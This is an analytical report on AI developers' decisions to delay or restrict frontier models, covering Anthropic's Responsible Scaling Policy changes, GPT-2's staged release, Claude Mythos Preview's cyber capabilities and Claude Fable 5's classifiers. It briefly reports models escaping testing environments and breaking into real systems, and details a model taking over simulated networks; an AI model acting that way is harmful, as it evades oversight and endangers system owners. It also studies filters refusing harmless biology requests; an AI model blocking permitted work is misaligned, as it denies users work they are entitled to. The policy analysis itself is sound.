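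The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. In this report's notation, that means e is negative or S is very large. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose.

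Some of Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. Test results had left its models in the "zone of ambiguity", and it thought the federal government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Some of the security it had envisioned for later models may also be more than any single company can achieve. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

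Another argument for the change is that the old policy's pause commitment, which was meant to guard against misses, could have caused some. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, and Williams and Freund report the worry that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the declaration. A severe penalty for finding danger can make the people who look for it less willing to find it. This is a good reason to distrust a company's assessment of its own models, but it can be addressed either by removing the penalty or by having someone outside the company make the assessment.

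### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix listing the situations in which Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The appendix keeps the three situations from the February version.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
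| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

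In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the displacement argument is about, or when it cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are. Developers reveal little about their unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It would then use its best judgment. Doubt about competitors is therefore enough to lift the promise to delay, whereas with Opus 4, Anthropic switched the safeguards on because it was unsure about the model.

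The delay commitments also apply to only one type of danger. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In the July version, this happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. A model that could help design a new pathogen would not activate the commitments unless it also crossed this threshold.

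*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's expectations may satisfy the first half of the "ahead" condition, which covers models it is about to develop. But the promise binds the company only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will reach the threshold soon.

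Anthropic can always be more cautious than its promises require. In April it added wording to clarify that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and in the July text it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. This wording preserves the option of waiting, but competitors, employees and regulators cannot rely on Anthropic to use it.

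### What a withdrawn promise costs

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. Under the old wording, another developer had to cross a threshold first, or be about to, and Anthropic had to add little to the risk itself. He wrote that Anthropic is now willing to cross first. He expects companies to use their rivals' conduct to excuse almost any level of risk, and others to become less willing to make sacrifices of their own.

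The forum discussion that Mowshowitz quotes was mostly about how firm the promise had ever been. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He still called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company to account for having made the promise. Another participant, davidad, argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards a wider agreement, but no longer did because that agreement had become implausible.

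Whether a promise has any value depends on how developers respond to each other. Suppose two developers have equally advanced models, each with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and S and H are 1 and 1,000 as before. If one waits, the other can prevent all the harm by waiting too. Waiting reduces expected harm by 5 and loses 1, so the other should wait. If one releases, the other can prevent only a tenth of the harm. Waiting then reduces expected harm by 0.5 and still loses 1, so the other should release. Both waiting and both releasing are stable outcomes, though both waiting is far better. Each developer's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

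When the probability of danger is between 0.1% and 1%, a credible promise to wait can move both developers to the better outcome, and a published exception makes the worse one more likely. Below that range neither developer should wait, and above it both should, whatever the other does. The range widens if a company that waits alone loses customers, since S is then higher for a lone pause than for a joint one. The example assumes that each developer counts all the harm to society. A developer that counts only its own losses may release its model even when the other waits.

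There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. This is not evidence that rivals would also copy a costly delay, but the possibility affects the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a visible delay persuades competitors to wait too, raising e from 0.1 to 0.9. The expected value of e is then 0.34, and the cut-off falls from 1% to about 0.3%. A company that says its example influences the industry should include this benefit when estimating what a pause would achieve.

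Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's policy change as permission to weaken their own commitments without matching the transparency it added. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Supporters of the policy change add that if one company paused alone, some companies just behind the frontier would see an opportunity rather than a warning.

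### Who estimates e

Each company estimates for itself how much its restraint would achieve, and it has an incentive to estimate low because a low estimate permits a release. If the true value of e is 0.5 and a developer puts it at 0.05, the developer will wait for a 2% chance of danger before acting, when it should act at 0.2%. A developer could make an error that large honestly, because e depends on rivals' unreleased models and on what attackers would do without the developer's model.

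Anthropic added some checks on this judgment. It must publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It might conclude that the industry's overall risk is high but go ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar dangers. In that case, it must explain how its competitors compare, how that affected the decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement and some supporting information. These rules expose the reasoning to criticism, but none lets an outsider stop a release.

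Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 required external review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Williams and Freund also argue that if this is a collective action problem, in which being careful alone puts a company at a disadvantage, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

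### How a lead makes waiting cheaper

Over a limited delay, e depends on how long rivals need to catch up. Suppose misuse would occur at a steady rate once the ability became available. A developer 12 weeks ahead that delays for six weeks prevents all the misuse that would have occurred in those weeks, so e is 1. If it delays for a year, rivals supply the ability for the last 40 weeks and e falls to 12/52 (about 0.23). Any benefit after the delay comes from the better safeguards the developer built during it, and those help less once attackers can use an unguarded equivalent. The worst case is a rival's open-weight release, because it cannot be withdrawn.

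Neither company's policy gives a figure for this gap. Events in 2026 suggest the gap was not large for hacking. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their testing environments that summer, and some broke into real systems. Several developers therefore had models capable of serious cyber incidents at about the same time. These incidents do not show how closely the models matched, or how soon a rival could reproduce an ability that one company had withheld.

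On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to new frontier models and said he might extend it in January. He said the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had no assurance that its rivals would wait, although OpenAI had also paused in August.

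The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never wait alone. Mowshowitz had written that he would admit to being wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. But six weeks is a weak test of the prediction, especially if the company is ahead. Karpf (2026) judged in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race and pointed to its two consecutive profitable quarters. A company in that position may lose some sales during a short delay but keep its lead. A delay long enough for a rival to overtake Anthropic would be a harder test, and CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested the company would not stand by while competitors passed it.

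Leading may also speed up a company's rivals, an effect that the displacement argument tends to omit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a company in front can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a careful leader that pauses loses some influence but also slows the field. A full estimate of S would subtract that benefit.

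### Waiting together

In mid-September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping US export controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to Karpf, Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably.

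Coordination would address displacement directly. If every developer with a comparable model waits, no one loses customers to a rival and e returns to 1, so the cut-off in the earlier example falls from 1% back to 0.1%. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

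Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI, and they based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply. The allegation does not prove that there was an agreement, but the suit shows that even public support for a joint slowdown can bring legal costs, which makes coordination more expensive.

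The complaint also concerns a harm that companies can leave out of their own calculations. When one developer delays a harmless model, its customers can use a rival's, but they have no alternative if every developer delays. Coordination therefore makes a false alarm less harmful to each company but more harmful to the public. A joint pause needs stronger evidence of danger than the companies would require if they considered only their own losses, and someone other than the companies needs to judge that evidence.

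A slowdown can also protect whoever is already ahead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The suspicion is reasonable even if the danger is real, because the leading company gains the most from a rule that stops everyone where they are.

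By November Amodei was suggesting that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause in training was warranted, CyberScoop reports. This goes some way towards the regulation that Williams and Freund had said Anthropic's argument required. If a pause bound every US developer, none would lose customers to a domestic rival, and the companies that profit from a low estimate of e would no longer be the ones making it. Displacement to developers abroad would remain, as would any open-weight models already in circulation.

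## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview: two models withheld and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws. Critics accused both companies of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and some of Anthropic's critics cited GPT-2 as the precedent. A developer that raises a false alarm may lose credibility that it may need later, when a model really is dangerous. The S/H rule leaves out this loss of credibility, which is the cost K.

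### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training code and data. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what people should publish.

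OpenAI did not base the decision on a capability threshold, and it had not said what evidence would lead it to release the rest. Over the next nine months it published the larger versions one at a time. The table lists each version's size in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The ratings come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported with the final release.

| Release in 2019 | Largest public version | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
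|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | no rating reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Readers found the full GPT-2 model's text only slightly more convincing than text from the version already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw people discuss misusing the model for purposes such as spam and phishing, but found only a few explicit plans and no sign of anyone writing code for such misuse. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by the May release. Solaiman and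 colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest it was worried about. They also admitted that watching forums would not reveal what skilled criminal groups or governments were doing.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI still released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

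By then withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had reproduced it. A student in Munich decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Other organisations had released larger models by November. In the S/H rule, e, the share of harm that withholding prevents, had therefore fallen towards zero. But while OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back, its example influenced some other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private.

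Much of the criticism in 2019 was about how OpenAI had raised the alarm. The digital rights group EFF argued that OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, whether or not withholding the model was right, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed accusations that the company was trying to generate hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging full release, described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase much stronger than OpenAI's own wording but the one people remember. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

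### Clark's second thoughts

Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. His main lesson, quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), was that people who understand a technology can foresee risks that will arrive eventually, but have "a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He compared them to traders who are right about the market but run out of money before it moves.

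This is a particular problem for capability thresholds, because a threshold applies to one model at a time. Someone can correctly predict that machine-written text will pollute public debate and still be wrong that GPT-2 will do it. By 2024, Willison notes, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20 and download much larger ones for free.

Clark also worried about the reaction to restrictive proposals. He had come to disagree with proposals such as licences for AI developers, obstacles to large open-source models and a worldwide halt to development. He argued that people who believe AI may destroy humanity feel justified in proposing almost anything, and don't notice how unreasonable it sounds to those who don't share their intuitions. In his view, their proposals then create an organised opposition. He added that governments seldom give back powers. He still supported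 one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do.

So a false alarm can make the next warning less believable, and it can also lead some people to oppose the next precaution even if they believe the warning.

### "Dangerous to cry wolf"

Dario Amodei also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. By 2024 he was running Anthropic, and he said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that "it's actually dangerous to cry wolf". He argued that if a company calls a model risky and people can see that it is not, the company antagonises them and damages its standing in the debate. But he also argued that models were improving so fast that waiting for obvious harm was dangerous too.

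The S/H rule can take account of this. Suppose a false alarm costs K in credibility. Acting then costs S, plus K if the model turns out to be harmless, for an expected cost of S + (1 − p)K. Doing nothing still costs pH. Acting is cheaper when

p > (S + K)/(H + K).

With S = 1 and H = 1,000, the cut-off is 0.1% if the loss of credibility, K, is zero, 1.1% if K is 10, and 9.2% if K is 100. Research on tornado warnings and hospital alarms gives some idea of how much repeated false alarms weaken people's response.

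Amodei's answer was the if-then commitment, a promise to add safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic developed it with the evaluation group METR and the researcher Paul Christiano. The company imposes no heavy burdens until a model crosses the threshold. In Amodei's words, "you clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous". He added that the threshold needs a safety margin, so some harmless models will still cross it.

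The commitment protects credibility by reducing the number of damaging false alarms and by settling in advance what counts as evidence, so that outsiders can check whether the developer followed its own rule. OpenAI had made no comparable commitment for GPT-2.

About six months after the interview, Anthropic activated safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. This departed from the standard Amodei had described, but a narrow filter puts little of the company's credibility at risk. Withholding a model from the public is far more visible, so by Amodei's reasoning it calls for a demonstration that the model is dangerous.

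### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic said the general-purpose model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would instead give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

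In 2019, OpenAI wanted to give people time to study its model and adjust to convincing fake text. Anthropic instead wanted defenders to repair as much as possible before other developers had models with similar skills. It thought this would happen soon, and that those models might lack adequate safeguards. It also said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, and that it hoped eventually to let people use models of this class safely.

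As evidence, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that their maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
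- several flaws in Linux that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic could not publish the unrepaired flaws without helping attackers. For many of them, it released a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once Anthropic publishes the description. The hashes therefore committed Anthropic to its claims in April, when outsiders still had to take most of them on trust.

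### The sceptics

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for restricting the model, but many others did not. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, invoked the boy who cried wolf. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates, so readers could not tell how many of the reported flaws were mistakes.

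In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that one test had sandboxing, a common protection, turned off. He thought open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still took the demonstration as proof that regulation and security needed work, and objected mainly to the suggestion of an immediate threat.

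In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport cited figures to support the charge that Mythos was only an incremental advance. In 2024, GPT-4 could already exploit 87% of a set of known flaws, and Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 new ones. On one security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%. Newport also cited an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, in which eight cheap open-weight models all detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos.

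That experiment shows less than Newport suggested. A reader's comment below his essay quotes the experimenters' caveat that they had given the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, and considered the results an upper limit on what the models could do alone. Mythos had to find the faulty piece among the rest of the code. Khlaaf's point about false positives also applies to the small models, since a model that calls every piece of code faulty will flag every real flaw.

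Newport concluded that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. That is a reasonable rule, and by December there had been several checks on Mythos.

### What independent tests found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version succeeded in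 six of ten attempts and also solved a second network that the first version had failed to solve.

These results help explain why observers disagreed about the size of the advance. The average number of steps completed suggests steady progress, from 16 of 32 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos. But an attacker who completes 16 steps has not taken over the network, and a moderate gain in average skill can turn repeated failure into occasional success. That is enough for an attacker who can easily make many attempts.

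The institute cautioned that its test networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding falls short of the attacks on major infrastructure that newspaper columnists had imagined.

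### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported in May that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. This is strong evidence against the view that Mythos was a relabelled Opus, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

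The same update partly addressed Khlaaf's objection. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% of these were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical. Anthropic (2026) later reported that 94.2% of the 6,376 flaws reviewed by 2 November were real, a figure that covers all Claude models and all levels of severity.

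Both percentages look better than they are. Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, so the results may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates that the firms had not reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers, who know their software best, also gave lower severity ratings than Claude. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In the widely used program curl, only one of five reported flaws held up.

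Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that totals in Anthropic's public records did not agree, and that the records had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than repaired ones. Some withdrawals are innocent, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details. The discrepancies still made Anthropic's claims harder for outsiders to confirm.

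Repairs were the weakest part of the record. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By November, they had fixed 629 of 5,087 flaws of all kinds, or about 12%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move, found the lack of repairs suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic says that people, many of them volunteers, have to check each report and write each repair. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

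A real flaw is just as dangerous while it waits to be repaired, so the small number of repairs is not evidence that the flaws were imaginary. But with so few repaired, the precaution achieved less than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic withheld Mythos so that defenders could repair software before attackers got a similar model. If most of the reported flaws are still open by then, e is small for that software. Partners such as Mozilla, which employ people to fix their own code, gained much more from the delay than volunteer projects did.

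### Attacks and rivals

Attacks did not surge in the months after the announcement. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 1,061 flaws discovered with AI help and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws published in the period. Attackers had used one of 126 published flaws found through Anthropic's project. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence and that the effect so far was real but modest.

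These figures have two problems as a test of Anthropic's warning. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing began only in April and similar tools from Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so none of them ran for the whole half-year. More importantly, Garrity measured how often attackers exploited flaws found and reported mostly by defenders. Anthropic had warned about what attackers might do if they had such a model, and it was keeping Mythos away from them during those months. The figures are evidence against a different fear, that a flood of newly published flaws would immediately give attackers more to work with. Attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, although the total number published was 45% higher than in the previous six months.

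Anthropic was right that its lead would be short. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that by May the AI Security Institute had found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its forecast of how fast hacking skills would improve. The newer version of Mythos still beat GPT-5.5 in the institute's tests. The escapes from testing environments that summer also involved several companies' models, but none of this shows when a rival fully matched Mythos.

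### Why an averted danger is hard to score

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public behind new filters. Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended, that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous, and that some of the same people had been following a routine of "scare, hype, release" since GPT-2. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was damaging Anthropic's credibility seven years later.

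The timing gave Marcus some support. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that the company had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, and Anthropic released Fable 5 that month. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had safeguards, so a release with filters does not contradict its warning. This does not settle whether Anthropic rushed the safeguards.

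Marcus also argues that nothing terrible happened, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause visible harm. Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless. If the developer publishes it without safeguards, and a dangerous model would have an 80% chance of causing visible harm within a year, a quiet year should lower the observer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 17%. If the developer instead withholds the model and repairs the weaknesses it could exploit, so that even a dangerous model has only a 5% chance of causing visible harm, a quiet year should lower the estimate only to about 49%. Effective precautions therefore make the absence of disaster weaker evidence that a model was harmless, and a developer whose alarm was correct can still lose credibility as if it had been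 false.

If nobody can prove an alarm false, a developer can also raise one for publicity and later claim that its caution prevented a disaster. Call the gain from publicity G. If G is larger than S, the developer benefits from raising the alarm even when p is zero, so the alarm by itself is no evidence of danger. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. The warning was also politically useful to the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later cited Mythos as proof that the risks had become "undeniable", and argued that the US government should now be able to block the release of unsafe models. Mythos gave him a much stronger case for asking others to act than Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 had.

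A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to ignore its own description of a model, but it does not change how many of the model's ten attempts succeeded in a government laboratory. Outsiders can therefore judge whether an alarm was justified from what the model could do in independent tests, because precautions do not hide those results.

The evidence suggests that GPT-2 was a false alarm. From November 2019 anyone could download the full model without safeguards, so later events help show whether it was dangerous, which they do not for Mythos. OpenAI had found no serious misuse before that date, and Clark's retrospective treats the forecast as a lesson in bad timing. The decision to withhold the model was still defensible, because it delayed a research model by only nine months, OpenAI had said openly that it might be wrong, and any sensible cut-off produces some false alarms. The worst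 effect was the damage to credibility, much of it caused by headlines that left out OpenAI's doubts.

The warning about Mythos was largely right about the model's abilities. Independent testers confirmed that it could take over a weakly defended network, and outside reviewers confirmed that most of the flaws they examined were real. These findings meet Amodei's 2024 standard of showing danger before imposing a heavy burden, though much of the public proof arrived after the announcement. Anthropic overstated how severe many of the flaws were, and the sceptics were right to demand more data. Nobody knows how much damage a release without safeguards would have done, and this cannot be inferred from attack figures for a period when criminals did not have the model.

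On 2 June, Anthropic made a prediction that will be easier to check. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and said they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If some do and attacks remain rare, the case for having withheld Mythos will look much weaker.

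## Claude Fable 5: filters that blocked harmless requests

On 9 June 2026, two months after it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its classifiers sent almost all biology requests and many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most users could use the new model immediately, but biologists and security researchers found that they couldn't use it for much of their work.

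The alarm about Claude Fable 5 was probably correct. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. The dispute over the model was mostly about harmless requests that the filters blocked.

### What the classifiers blocked

Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, was for a small group of approved defenders. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice about the switch. Developers who used Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

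Earlier Claude models had a narrow filter for questions about biological weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow filter because it had become more worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained the Mythos-class models for the task. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

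Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aimed to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and all "high-risk dual use" work, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It also blocked a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find. It expected the filter to block some benign work, such as debugging, though it did not intend this.

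### The safety margin

A classifier estimates how risky a request is, and the developer sets the level of risk at which the filter blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a request must look "very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, to catch more harmful requests even though it would also block more harmless ones.

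The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, many of which get only slightly past a filter. A small breach can expose dangerous material if the filter blocks little beyond it. If the filter also blocks a wide band of related but harmless material, the attacker may get only an answer that would have been safe to provide.

### A broad filter instead of a delay

Anthropic knew that the filters would frustrate people. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Blocking nearly all biology requests let Anthropic release the model for other uses in the meantime.

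At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If every session is worth the same, users lose more than 20 times as much from an eight-week delay as from eight weeks of the broad filter. Even this overstates what users lose to the filter, because Opus 4.8 still answers many of the blocked requests. The filter is therefore much better than the delay, provided it works. It may let some harmful requests through, which can't happen while the model is unreleased.

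For a biologist, a delay and a release were nearly the same, since both meant working with Opus 4.8. But a delay would have given Anthropic a strong commercial reason to finish the classifier quickly, and that reason is weaker once the model is earning money from everyone else. Anthropic also had its own reasons to avoid a delay. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

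### How much harmless work the filters stopped

The 5% figure counts sessions, some of which contain many requests, and it includes correct blocks, so it does not measure how many requests were wrongly blocked. It may also understate users' frustration, because a biologist who gives up after one blocked session adds no more blocked sessions to the average. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate reply.

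*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small outside test from that June, which gives a better idea of what happened within biology. The testers put 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5's filter blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
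| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% means little, because the testers chose half of the subjects for being close to biology or chemistry. They also stressed that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but that difference comes from four questions. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The evidence that the filter blocked most school-level biology questions is much stronger, at least for the version running that day.

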